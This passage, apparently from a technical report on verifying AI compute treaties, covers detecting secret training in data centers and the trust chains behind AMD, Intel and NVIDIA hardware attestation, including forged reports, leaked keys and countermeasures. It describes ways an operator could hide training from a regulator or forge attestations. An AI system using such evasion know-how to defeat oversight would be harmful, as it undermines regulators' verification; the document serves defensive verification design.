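- 10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The target of 10²⁴ operations is the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Gloria Z rounds the result to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the GPUs run at full speed throughout. At 40% of that speed, training would take about 289 days.

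Secret training on a share f of the data center would reach the threshold in 10⁵/f seconds. To keep it below the threshold for a year, the regulator would have to keep f under about 0.32%, or 32 of the 10,000 GPUs. The company could also use a little of every GPU's time instead of setting whole GPUs aside. One percent of each GPU's time is about 14 minutes a day, although training in such short sessions would be awkward.

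If every GPU in the building had to attest, the company could no longer leave some out, provided that the regulator had a complete inventory. But each report would still cover only the moment when the chip produced it. The regulator also has to account for all the computing that the GPUs could have done:

**hidden work = total capacity − declared work − idle capacity**

The company declares its work in a log, which can use hashes to keep the prompts and answers private. It could hide activity by omitting work, overstating how much compute the declared work used, or claiming that busy GPUs were idle. Gloria Z discusses several kinds of evidence that could expose this.

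Counters on the chip could record how much computing each GPU does, and the regulator could compare the totals with the log. A chip could also block computing beyond a licensed amount. But detailed counters can reveal private information about the computation, so the regulator would want to see only coarse totals.

Power meters give evidence that doesn't depend on the software in the GPUs. In the example, secret training would add at most about 1% to the GPUs' total power use. The meter may be accurate enough to detect the increase, but the regulator would also have to predict the power use of the declared work to within 1%, and users' demand probably varies much more than that over a day. Meters on individual racks would be more useful, because 100 GPUs running steadily at full power could stand out even if the building's total looked normal.

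Network meters can measure the amount and timing of traffic without decrypting it. These measurements could show what kind of work the GPUs are doing, since training and answering prompts produce different traffic patterns. Gloria Z is unsure how much detail power and network measurements can provide while preserving privacy.

**Sampled recomputation** tests whether the declarations are accurate. In one design, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The company must show that each selected packet belongs to work it already declared, using a hash tree like the one for model weights, and then repeat the computation in a confidential virtual machine. If 1% of the declarations are false, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95.

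The company could instead overstate the resource use in every declaration by 1%. More samples would then help only if each recomputation measured resource use accurately enough to reveal such a small difference. Recomputation also can't find undeclared work that sent nothing through the gateway. It is useful mainly in combination with the meters, because accurate declarations can't account for the power that secret work used.

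The auditor could also send surprise challenges, such as having a GPU run a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to hold. A GPU with a different model in memory could not load the right one in time. The company would have to prepare for these challenges while keeping its false log consistent with the power and network records.

Gloria Z considers this accounting one of the hardest problems and says there is no settled design for it, even for a data center whose location is known. Researchers have demonstrated promising verification protocols with a small model inside a CPU's TEE, but she says the protocols still need to be tested with frontier models in production.

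## Who issues hardware identities and what that power allows

A signature on an attestation report shows only that some key signed it. Gloria Z notes that connecting that key to a real chip takes a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, in this case one processor or GPU. The manufacturer signs these certificates, so anyone who relies on a report also trusts the manufacturer to certify only keys that its own chips hold.

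### How AMD certifies a chip

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out how AMD issues its certificates, and Asad and colleagues describe what happens inside the chip. The path from factory to report is as follows:

1. During manufacture, AMD fuses a secret S into the chip.
2. The chip's security processor derives a signing key from S and from v, the version numbers of its firmware: K = f(S, v). AMD calls K the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The function f works in one direction only, so nobody can recover S from K.
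3. The operator or the verifier asks AMD's Key Distribution System for a certificate for K, giving the chip's identifier and v.
4. AMD's system creates the certificate on the spot and signs it with an intermediate key, which AMD's root key has certified.
5. The security processor signs reports with K, and the verifier follows the certificates from K up to the root.

A chip's certificate lasts seven years, while the root and intermediate certificates last 25. Nearly every processor generation has its own root.

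The request in step 3 does not contain the chip's public key, so AMD's system has to supply it. AMD could hardly have recorded every possible key in the factory, because on Milan and Genoa chips v consists of three numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which allows 128³ × 256, or about 537 million, keys per chip. AMD also offers certificates for firmware it hasn't released yet, so that customers can prepare for an update. AMD therefore probably keeps a copy of S, or of something derived from it, and could calculate the private key as well. This is an inference, since the specification doesn't describe what AMD stores. Asad and colleagues write that only the chip's fused secrets can produce its signing keys, which would still be true if AMD had a copy of those secrets.

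AMD offers a different signing key for cloud providers that don't want customers to be able to identify individual chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines this key as unique to one provider and firmware version. AMD keeps a secret seed for each provider and processor generation, and the provider loads the key derived from that seed into its machines.

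Asad and colleagues consider the VCEK and VLEK equivalent, except that only the VCEK identifies the chip. But a thief could use a stolen VLEK to impersonate any of that provider's machines of the same generation and firmware version, rather than just one chip as with a stolen VCEK. A verifier also can't use a VLEK certificate to check that a machine is on a list of approved processors.

### How Intel certifies a processor

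Intel's TDX uses the certificates that Intel created for its older SGX system. Intel (2020) specifies the chain:

1. Each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which depends on the processor and on its firmware versions.
2. A small Intel program in the processor uses the PCK to certify a separate attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs the reports.
4. Intel certifies the PCK through one of two intermediate authorities, depending on whether the server has one processor or several.
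5. Both authorities lead to a single Intel root, whose certificate is valid until the end of 2049.

The operator of a server with one processor can request a certificate from Intel without first registering the machine. The request contains an encrypted identifier and version numbers, so Intel must already have something from which it can get the public key. Safeheron, a digital-asset custody company, writes on its blog that Intel generates a root provisioning key for each processor and keeps a database of these keys. A blog is weak evidence about Intel's internal practice, but this account fits the way the service works.

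Intel says it removes every trace of another fused key, the root seal key, after manufacture. This key is separate from the provisioning key, so deleting it doesn't stop Intel from certifying any key it chooses.

A server with several processors creates its own root keys and sends them to Intel. Intel stores these keys if the operator registers the server directly, but discards them after deriving the public key if the operator sends them with a certificate request. The certificate has a "CachedKeys" flag that shows whether Intel kept the keys. A relying party could accept only certificates for which Intel kept no copy, but it would have to trust Intel to set the flag accurately.

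### How NVIDIA certifies a GPU

NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host machine. The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key derived from this identity.

NVIDIA also supplies nearly everything a verifier needs to judge the report. It runs a verification service, a service that publishes reference values, and one that reports whether a certificate is still valid. NVIDIA signs the reference values, which cover the GPU's firmware and driver.

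Using another company's verifier reduces this dependence on NVIDIA only slightly. Intel sells a verification service, Trust Authority, that can check GPU reports with its own software, but Intel says this software still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The service protects a customer if NVIDIA's verification service is down or gives a wrong verdict, but not if NVIDIA certifies a false identity or publishes a false reference value.

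The table compares the three systems. The row on reference values covers only the manufacturer's firmware and drivers, because the values for the AI service must come from whoever audited it.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | Fused secret | Fused root keys; servers with several processors add their own | Fused private key |
| Key that signs reports | VCEK, from the chip's secret and firmware versions, or a VLEK that the provider loads | Attestation key, certified by the PCK | Attestation key that derives from the chip's identity |
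| Intermediate certificates | One per generation for each kind of key | One for single-processor servers, one for the rest | Two levels in the general device directory of NVIDIA (2023) |
| Root certificate | One for nearly every processor generation | One for all processors | NVIDIA's own |
| Source of chip certificates | AMD's Key Distribution System | Intel's Provisioning Certification Service | NVIDIA |
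| Reference values | Version numbers in the certificate; the verifier sets a minimum | Signed list that rates each version | Signed values for firmware and driver |
| Revocation | One list per generation for each kind of key | Lists from the root and both intermediates | Online status service |

### When the manufacturer also runs the machines

In Gloria Z's example of an AI assistant on a rented server, the server is an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Amazon designs and operates that hardware and signs its attestations, so the user has to rely on Amazon for proof that Amazon is running the right software. Apple is in much the same position with the servers behind its AI features, which use Apple's own chips.

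Meta could forge a report from an AMD processor only with AMD's help, a stolen key, or an attack on the chip itself. If one company both issues the hardware identities and runs the servers, its management can decide to forge a report. Its attestations can still protect users from a dishonest administrator or an intruder, as long as the people who run the servers have no access to the certificate keys. A public log of approved software, such as Apple's, makes it harder for the company to deny later what it approved. But a court order to that company could cover both the servers and the keys.

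### What each power would allow

A manufacturer has five powers over attestation. The "Misuse" column covers dishonesty and coercion together, because a manufacturer can do the same things under government orders as by choice.

| Power | Misuse | Error | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating or certifying identities | Certify a key that is in no chip, or use a copy of a real chip's key | A fake or compromised chip passes as genuine | The thief can make valid reports for any measurement |
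| Signing firmware | Sign firmware that records false measurements or exposes protected memory | A flaw exposes every chip with that version | The thief can sign such firmware and install it on any machine under their control |
| Publishing reference values | Approve an altered driver or altered firmware | Verifiers accept bad versions or reject good ones | The thief can get altered software approved |
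| Declaring versions safe | Hide a flaw or delay the warning | Verifiers accept vulnerable machines or reject sound ones | The thief can have an old, flawed version rated as current |
| Revoking identities | Shut out an honest service, or leave a leaked key in use | The wrong chips lose their status, or a leaked key keeps it | The thief can shut out honest services |

Coercion can be harder to discover than dishonesty, because a government can order the manufacturer to target one operator and forbid its staff to mention the order.

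Only control over identities lets someone forge a report without a chip. Misusing control over firmware requires installing the bad firmware on a real machine, which is an obstacle for an outsider but not for an operator who wants to deceive a regulator. A false reference value or safety rating does not forge a report, but it makes the verifier accept a machine it should have rejected. Someone must still exploit the flaw in that machine.

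Wrongful revocation usually causes an outage. A service whose users' apps require a valid report would stop working even if its hardware and software were sound.

Intel partly separates these powers by using different keys. The key that signs its list of version ratings cannot issue certificates, so someone who stole only that key could get an old version rated as current but could not create a processor identity. However, the same root key certifies both keys, so someone who stole the root key could do both.

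### Why completeness gives no protection against a false identity

A verifier accepts a report if four conditions hold:

- The certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root.
- The signature matches the public key in the certificate.
- The measurement m equals the reference value m*.
- The report contains the verifier's nonce and the right connection key.

A party that can issue certificates can satisfy all four conditions on an ordinary computer, without a TEE. It generates a key, certifies it as belonging to a chip with current firmware (the chip need not exist), and signs a report containing m*, the nonce and a connection key of its own.

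The completeness guarantee applies only to deployments that hardware has measured. When an attestation is forged, no hardware has measured the deployment, so the guarantee does not apply.

A copied chip key has the same effect, but the forger can impersonate only that chip. If the verifier accepts only listed machines, that particular chip must be on the list, whereas someone who can issue certificates can issue one naming any listed chip.

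Such a forgery might also leave little trace. AMD creates certificates on request and doesn't store them in its distribution system. Each combination of chip and firmware version should have only one VCEK, so two certificates for the same combination with different public keys would be strong evidence of a forgery or a serious error. But somebody would have to collect certificates from many verifiers and compare them to find such a pair.

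### When firmware proves faulty

AMD and Intel tie signing keys to firmware versions so they can recover from a flaw. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 1 of AMD's firmware and obtains the key K₁ = f(S, 1). AMD fixes the flaw in version 2, and the chip's new key is K₂ = f(S, 2). The attacker cannot calculate K₂ from K₁. A verifier that requires at least version 2 rejects any report signed with K₁, because the certificate for K₁ lists version 1. The verifier has to read the version from the certificate, as WhatsApp's app now does.

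This recovery doesn't work if the attacker has obtained S, because S produces the keys for every version. A firmware update can't replace S, which is fused into the chip.

The verifier also has to know which version to check, since an AMD report contains four:

- The version running now.
- The version that the chip used to derive the signing key. It can be older than the running version, so that a machine can keep signing reports until it has its new certificate.
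- The oldest version to which the operator can return.
- The version that was running when the virtual machine started.

Asad and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for the firmware version behind the signing key. It makes sense to also set one for the version in place when the virtual machine started, because otherwise an attacker could compromise the machine under old firmware and the operator could then update the firmware while the machine kept running. Newer AMD reports also list which security fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

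Intel publishes a signed list that gives each combination of component versions a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". The verifier checks the entries from newest to oldest and stops at the first one whose minimum versions the machine meets for every component. In Intel's sample list, the newest entry requires at least version 11 of one component, and the next requires at least version 5. A machine that has version 8 of that component and meets every other requirement matches the second entry and is rated "OutOfDate".

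The date Intel changes a rating depends on which list the verifier requests. Intel commonly updates its "early" list on the day it discloses a flaw, and its "standard" list 12 months later. The standard list is the default, so a verifier that keeps it may treat a machine as up to date for a year after its flaw became public. The delay gives operators time to install the update, but a regulator who suspects an operator should use the early list.

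### When a key leaks

If a key leaks from one chip, the manufacturer should revoke that chip's certificate. Intel can do this because each processor's certificate has its own serial number, and Intel's revocation lists identify certificates by those numbers.

An ordinary revocation list cannot single out one AMD chip, because all chip certificates in AMD's specification have the serial number zero. AMD can revoke an intermediate key, but that would invalidate the certificates of every chip that depends on it. It could also refuse to issue new certificates for a chip whose key has leaked, but existing ones would remain valid for up to seven years. When Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's service, AMD was still issuing certificates for chips whose keys were freely available online. A verifier may therefore have to keep its own list of AMD chips to exclude.

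NVIDIA can place a certificate on hold, which normally means a suspension it may later lift. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which describes the results of its verification service, lists a warning for this case. Software that reads only the main result might miss the warning, so whoever builds the verifier should decide in advance whether to reject a GPU that has one.

Revocation protects future exchanges, but the relying party also has to decide whether to trust earlier reports. Suppose a regulator verified a report in January and a key leak became public in March. The signature on the January report is still valid, but someone may already have had the key in January. The revocation date can't rule this out, because it shows when the manufacturer acted, not when the key leaked.

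Reports kept as evidence also need an independent record of when they existed. If the operator kept the reports and produces them in March, it could have used the leaked key to write them the day before. This isn't possible if the regulator chose the nonce in January and stored the reply, because nobody can insert a different reply in March. Revocation also can't recover a prompt that a user sent because they trusted a forged report.

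### Attacks on the hardware from 2024 to 2026

These keys can leak. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP processors (Milan), which let them forge reports for any firmware version. They add that the flaw the researchers started from has a patch. The patch doesn't help a chip whose secret someone already has, and a verifier can't tell which chips those are. A cautious verifier could reject the whole generation, which is easy because Milan has its own root certificate.

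In August 2024, a researcher said he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor. Intel (2024) replied that the work involved physical access to machines without current fixes or the recommended configuration.

In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD processors. Both manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of their TEEs' protection, and no firmware update fixes the problem. In 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), which lets someone who controls a server's host software defeat SEV-SNP's protection, and AMD released a firmware fix.

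Asad and colleagues argue that the physical attacks confirm AMD's decision to exclude such attacks from its design, but what AMD excludes can change. After an earlier physical attack, AMD added a startup check to its firmware, and the attestation report now shows whether the chip completed it.

An attacker who needs only one key can choose the easiest chip to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leaking its key. If a verifier accepts any of a million chips, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it accepts only 500 listed chips, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The 0.05% figure does not apply if an operator sets out to extract a key from its own listed chip.

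### Whether attestation only shifts trust

A common objection to attestation is that it only shifts trust from the operator to the manufacturer. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, largely accept this description. They write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", but argue that this is an improvement.

On an ordinary cloud server, a customer must trust the hypervisor, the management software and every employee with enough access to them. With attestation, most of these can no longer read the customer's data unnoticed. The assumptions the customer still has to make are few and public, so researchers know where to look for failures.

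The manufacturer is also usually a separate company from the operator. AMD has little reason to care which system prompt a customer uses, and helping one customer deceive a regulator would risk its reputation with all of them. An operator that could once lie by itself now usually needs an accomplice, a stolen key or a successful attack on the hardware.

But reputation deters a manufacturer only if the manufacturer expects to be caught, so it protects better against widespread cheating than against a targeted forgery. Researchers around the world would have a chance to find a backdoor built into every chip, while a single false certificate, issued for one operator and used for one afternoon, might reach only the verifier it was meant to deceive.

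Outsiders also have limited ways to check what they trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the protection in NVIDIA's H100 generation works from scattered sources, because there are no public specifications and much of the system is proprietary. CENSUS had the same difficulty with Intel's TDX module. Even if an operator let an auditor inspect its servers, the auditor couldn't confirm that a manufacturer had destroyed its copy of a key.

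Intel's single root covers all its processors that use this system, so a failure there would affect all of them. An AI service usually needs a CPU and a GPU, and the user's text passes through both. If they come from different companies, either manufacturer alone could break the privacy promise. If each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

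AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, so one government has legal power over all three. This may be acceptable to a European hospital that worries about its cloud provider's employees, but it is a much bigger problem for a foreign government that wants to verify an American company's compliance with a treaty.

Buyers have little power to demand better terms. An AI company that depends on NVIDIA's GPUs can't switch suppliers just because it dislikes how NVIDIA handles certificates. Even after buying the hardware, it still needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because verifiers need current status information. Intel's sample list of version ratings, for instance, is due for replacement after 30 days.

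The shift is also incomplete. As Asad and colleagues point out, the company that runs the hypervisor usually houses the hardware too, so the customer still has to trust that company not to attack the chip, and now has to trust the manufacturer as well.

The word "only" in the objection is too strong for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider's administrators lose an easy way to read the hospital's data, and the chip manufacturer has little to gain from helping them. The objection is much stronger for a regulator checking a company that keeps the chips in its own building, because the regulator still has to trust the company not to attack the chips. If the company also makes the chips, the regulator also relies on it to certify the evidence about itself.

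## Reducing reliance on a single manufacturer

Most ways for a relying party to reduce its dependence on a manufacturer bring in a third party to vouch for the chip, check its reports or watch what the manufacturer signs. The relying party then has to trust that third party too. Many of these methods were still unfinished in 2026.

### Lists of machines and proof of custody

A verifier can reject any processor whose identifier isn't on a list, as Trail of Bits recommended for WhatsApp's app, so a key stolen from an unlisted chip is useless. But the list doesn't show where the machines are now, so some designs add a custody endorsement, a signed statement about who controls a machine.

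Some blockchain networks used to let anyone with a valid attestation report join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, reviews how these networks responded to the physical attacks of 2025. Every network that published a response either restricted who could join or had already done so. The author works for Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

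Intel's form of custody endorsement is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Three Intel engineers describe the format, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. It works as follows:

1. Each Intel platform has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence.
2. The cloud provider signs a statement that the platform with this identifier belongs to a named owner, with a start and an end date.
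3. The verifier checks the provider's signature and compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the evidence.
4. If they match, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result, and the relying party decides whether to accept that owner.

Intel doesn't sign these endorsements, so the relying party has to choose whose signatures to accept. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool gives each one a lifetime of five years unless the provider sets a shorter one. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that a dishonest data center could remove an endorsed machine and keep using its endorsement until it expires. A provider can reduce this risk by signing the endorsements for each batch of machines under a separate certificate, because revoking that certificate cancels all the endorsements in the batch.

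POE does little to limit Intel's own power. The identifier also appears in the certificate that Intel issues for the processor, so someone who can issue Intel certificates could create one with an endorsed machine's identifier, and the comparison in step 3 would succeed. POE is mainly useful against keys from machines in the wrong hands.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) as stronger evidence of location. DCEA uses a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. The TPM and the Intel processor both record how the virtual machine started, and the verifier compares the two records. The processor's report can also contain a hash of the TPM's signing key, which makes it hard for an operator to combine a processor report from its own building with a TPM report from a cloud data center.

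The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud's Intel TDX machines. It would not work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers that DCEA compares. They also assume the chip manufacturer is honest, so DCEA, like POE, defends against operators.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database of machines for cases where a provider can't or won't sign an endorsement. One member, zkVerify (2025), describes the database as a shared public registry that links hardware to verified locations. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, a group of independent members must approve each machine.

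In 2026, only the lowest of the service's three planned levels was operating, according to the Ethereum forum post. At that level, people confirm that a particular provider controls the hardware. The public could not yet search the registry, and checking every processor by hand is too slow for large fleets.

POE was also at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's developer forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. The format was still a draft in July 2026, and AMD had announced no equivalent by the time of the Ethereum forum post.

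A reader of that post objected that its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that these companies keep the machines out of attackers' hands, which the manufacturers' attestations don't show. This is a good answer for a customer who rents a server, but a company that owns its data center would be signing its own endorsements. A regulator would need an inspector to sign them instead and to keep checking that the machines are still there.

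### Identities from the owner or an inspector

The owner of a chip can go further than listing it and certify the chip's public key directly. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-center hardware, has drafted a specification for this with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. The owner does the following when a device arrives:

1. It sends the device a nonce and asks for one of the device's public keys.
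2. The device returns the public key in a message that it signs with a key the manufacturer has already certified.
3. The owner checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature.
4. The owner signs its own certificate for the public key and stores it on the device.

From then on, verifiers can check the device's reports against the owner's root key. The owner has to trust the manufacturer's certificate only on the day of step 3. If a thief steals the manufacturer's root key a year later, verifiers that accept only the owner's root will reject any identities the thief creates. The manufacturer also can't shut out a working machine by revoking its own certificate.

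A device can hold certificates from several parties at once, such as the manufacturer, the data center and a tenant. An inspector could presumably issue one in the same way, although the draft doesn't discuss inspectors.

A new certificate alone doesn't help if the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's secret. Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity keys, can deal with this by adding a second secret:

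K = f(S, E)

Here S is the secret from the factory, and E is a random number that the owner can program into the chip on arrival. The Open Compute Project presents E as protection against somebody who extracts S before delivery. E should also protect against a manufacturer that kept S, because S alone is not enough to calculate K. If an inspector programs E and keeps it secret, the operator doesn't know it either.

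Some of the device's keys also depend on a hash of its firmware. If the firmware changes, those keys change too, and the owner's certificate no longer matches. Restoring the old firmware makes the certificate work again.

The manufacturer still designs the circuits that handle K, and those circuits could leak it. The draft's section on confidential computing is also blank, so it is unclear how a confidential virtual machine's report would use these keys.

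### Public logs of certificates and firmware

Verifiers can make a false certificate harder to hide by accepting a chip's certificate only if it appears in a public log whose entries nobody can change. A forger who certifies a new key for an existing chip then has to publish the certificate, and anyone watching the log can see that the chip has two keys for the same firmware version. Browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for website certificates.

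Publicly logging chip certificates to expose forgeries still seems to be only an idea. AMD would have to start publishing the certificates it creates. Verifiers could instead pool the certificates they receive, but they would catch a one-off forgery only if the verifier that received it took part.

A log also doesn't reveal a copied chip key, because the forger can use the chip's genuine certificate. It exposes a false identity only after the fact, when a verifier may already have accepted it. Somebody other than the manufacturer should run the log or keep a copy of it, since otherwise the manufacturer could show different entries to different people. Operators may also object to a public log because it would contain many platform identifiers, which Bronk and colleagues point out can be used to track platforms.

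Firmware can go into a log too. The Trusted Computing Group suggests publishing the programs that operators deploy, along with a log that exposes later tampering. If verifiers required the same for firmware, a manufacturer that signed a special version for one customer would have to publish it or risk having verifiers reject it.

How well logging works depends on what the attestation report contains. Intel's TDX report includes a hash of the module that isolates virtual machines, so a verifier can look for that hash in a log. AMD's report identifies the security processor's firmware by version number. If AMD signed a malicious version under an approved number, the report would look normal whatever the log contained. To let verifiers check the firmware against a log, AMD would have to add a hash of the firmware to the report or make the signing key depend on one.

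### Independent verifiers

A customer who checks attestation reports with the manufacturer's own service depends on the manufacturer both to provide the evidence and to judge it. Veraison, from the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium, is an open-source alternative. Whoever runs such a verifier can require newer firmware than the manufacturer does, exclude chips with leaked keys, or keep accepting a machine after a wrongful revocation.

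A verifier can also use reference values from an auditor. An IETF draft (2026) would make this easier by defining one format, CoRIM, for endorsements and reference values from different suppliers. Intel's POE uses the same format.

Veraison is software that people can use now, but it doesn't protect against a false identity because it relies on the same manufacturer's certificates. Sokolov notes that users also have to trust that the verifier is independent.

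Supporting many kinds of chip also creates a security risk. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that Veraison and a similar program, Trustee, need separate code for each platform. That code runs directly on the verifier, so a bug in the code for one manufacturer's chips can compromise the results for all of them. This gives whoever runs the verifier a reason to support only a few well-known platforms, which makes it harder for a new manufacturer to compete.

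Their alternative, TrustMee, lets the attested machine supply the checking program along with its evidence:

1. The machine sends its evidence and identifies the program that can check it.
2. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with the rest of the verifier.
3. The program checks the evidence and returns the measurements it contains.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with its policy. It signs a result that includes the program's hash and, if available, the public key of whoever signed the program.
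5. The relying party decides whether it trusts that program.

This evidence isn't quite "self-verifying", the researchers' term for it, because a dishonest operator could supply a program that approves everything. Somebody therefore has to review the program and publish its hash as a reference value. The researchers expect the chip's manufacturer to write the program in most cases, although other trusted projects could do so.

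TrustMee includes checking programs for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, but not for GPUs. After the first run, it was about as fast as Trustee for both Intel systems. For AMD it took less than 3 milliseconds longer, provided the verifier's own machine handled the cryptography. TrustMee is a research prototype. It could make chips from a new manufacturer easier to use, but it assumes the hardware's reports are accurate, so it doesn't protect against a manufacturer that lies.

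### Open designs and keys from physical variation

If a chip's design is public, outsiders can check how it derives its keys and whether any circuit could reveal them. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as established projects with open designs, and says some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She considers open hardware the right direction for international agreements, because each side could inspect what it has to trust.

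A public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Gloria Z acknowledges that chip production is still opaque. Researchers are working on ways to inspect finished chips without destroying them. An open root of trust is also a small part of a server processor. The manufacturer can keep the rest secret, including the circuits that encrypt memory, and can still certify a key that isn't in any chip.

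A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to put a secret into the chip at the factory. The chip derives its key from tiny random differences between its circuits. For example, some memory cells tend to start as 0 and others as 1 when the power comes on, because of slight imbalances that the factory can't control. The pattern is different in every chip but nearly the same each time a given chip starts. The chip uses stored correction data to recover the same key despite the few cells that vary.

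The factory therefore has no list of secrets to lose or hand over. But somebody still has to read each chip's public key and certify it, and a remote verifier can't tell from the certificate whether the key came from a PUF or an ordinary computer. The relying party still has to trust whoever issued the certificate, so Gloria Z seems too optimistic in writing that trust in the origin of keys is unavoidable unless something like a PUF ties identities to chips. Combining a PUF with an open design and an inspector who certifies the key in person would be much stronger than using a PUF alone.

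It is also a long way off for AI servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year research program to build a signing chip with a PUF. A full TEE from the same initiative still needs a feasibility study. According to the author, probing the chip for its key tends to destroy the physical variation the key is derived from. The author softened the description of this protection after a reader objected.

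### When two manufacturers are two witnesses

Gloria Z suggests involving more keys to spread trust across several parties. This works only if the reports signed with those keys cover the same fact. Suppose a service has an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and the relying party wants to know which model is running. Only the AMD report contains the model's hash, so the relying party can't use a genuine NVIDIA report to detect a false hash in a forged AMD report, and still depends on AMD's key alone to identify the model.

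A GPU could provide a second source of evidence if it hashed the weights in its own memory and signed the result. NVIDIA would have to add this feature, and the auditor would need to know how the software arranges the weights in memory.

DCEA comes closer, because the cloud provider's TPM and Intel's processor both record how the virtual machine started. But both would have to record the model's hash to confirm which model the virtual machine loaded. On servers where the customer installs the host software, the prototype also uses another Intel feature to measure that software, so both records depend partly on Intel.

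Another option is for an auditor to take a sample of requests that the service has answered, repeat them with the approved model on another manufacturer's chips, and compare the answers. If the service had used a different model, many of the answers would not match, even if its attestation report was a perfect forgery.

Small numerical differences make this comparison difficult, because rounding errors depend on the order of additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and this check deliberately uses chips that may order them differently.

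If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Each word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the answer may then be completely different. An auditor can avoid this by giving the second machine the original answer and having it work out, at each position, which word it would have picked after the original words before it. A disagreement at one position then doesn't carry over to the next. If the model picks words partly at random, the auditor also needs a record of the random numbers.

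Suppose honest chips from two manufacturers disagree on 1% of words, while a substituted model disagrees on 3%. Over 5,000 words, the auditor would expect about 50 disagreements from the honest service and 150 from the substituted model. If the disagreements are independent, the standard deviations are only about 7 and 12, so a limit of 100 would separate the two cases almost perfectly. However, a lightly altered model might stay under the limit, as might a model that misbehaves only on rare prompts, if the sample includes none of them.

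### Why privacy is different

Comparing answers from two machines can't show that a service kept a prompt private, because a machine can give the right answer and also send the prompt to someone else. Repeating the work on a second machine makes privacy worse, since another manufacturer's chip now has the prompt. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that adding operators makes a wrong answer easier to catch, but each operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak.

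Secure multi-party computation avoids this problem by splitting the secret between machines. If the secret is a number x, one machine gets a random number a and the other gets x − a. Neither can work out x from its own share, but they can calculate with their shares and combine the results. A thief would need to compromise both machines to learn x. The extra communication slows the work considerably, which would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

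### Independent failures and common causes

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two manufacturers' roots has a 1% chance of compromise, and that a forger must compromise both. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now add a 0.5% chance of a single event that compromises both, such as one government compelling both companies. The total is:

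0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, a 0.5% chance of government pressure. With one manufacturer, the total risk would be about 1.5%, so the second manufacturer is still worth having. A third would reduce the total only from 0.51% to 0.50%. Reducing the chance of government pressure to 0.1% would help much more, bringing the total for two manufacturers down to about 0.11%.

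Choosing manufacturers under different governments is therefore more useful than adding more from the same country. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty, which would rule out relying on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA alone. TSMC in Taiwan makes advanced chips for both AMD and NVIDIA, so a compromised factory could also affect both companies' chips at once.

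The same government may also have power over the cloud provider. The Ethereum forum post cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and gives a figure of more than 11,000 in 2023. The post suggests that one government could get data from the cloud provider and signing keys from the chip manufacturer, but calls the part about the manufacturer speculative. A demand for records might not cover signing keys, though another kind of order could. Cloud endorsements add little protection if one government can compel both the provider and the manufacturer.

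### What each countermeasure limits

The table compares the countermeasures with the manufacturer's five powers. "Exposes" means that someone who checks can discover the misuse, perhaps only after it happens. The last row lists what a manufacturer could still do even if a relying party used every countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Certifying identities | Signing firmware | Publishing reference values | Declaring versions safe | Revoking identities |
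|---|---|---|---|---|---|
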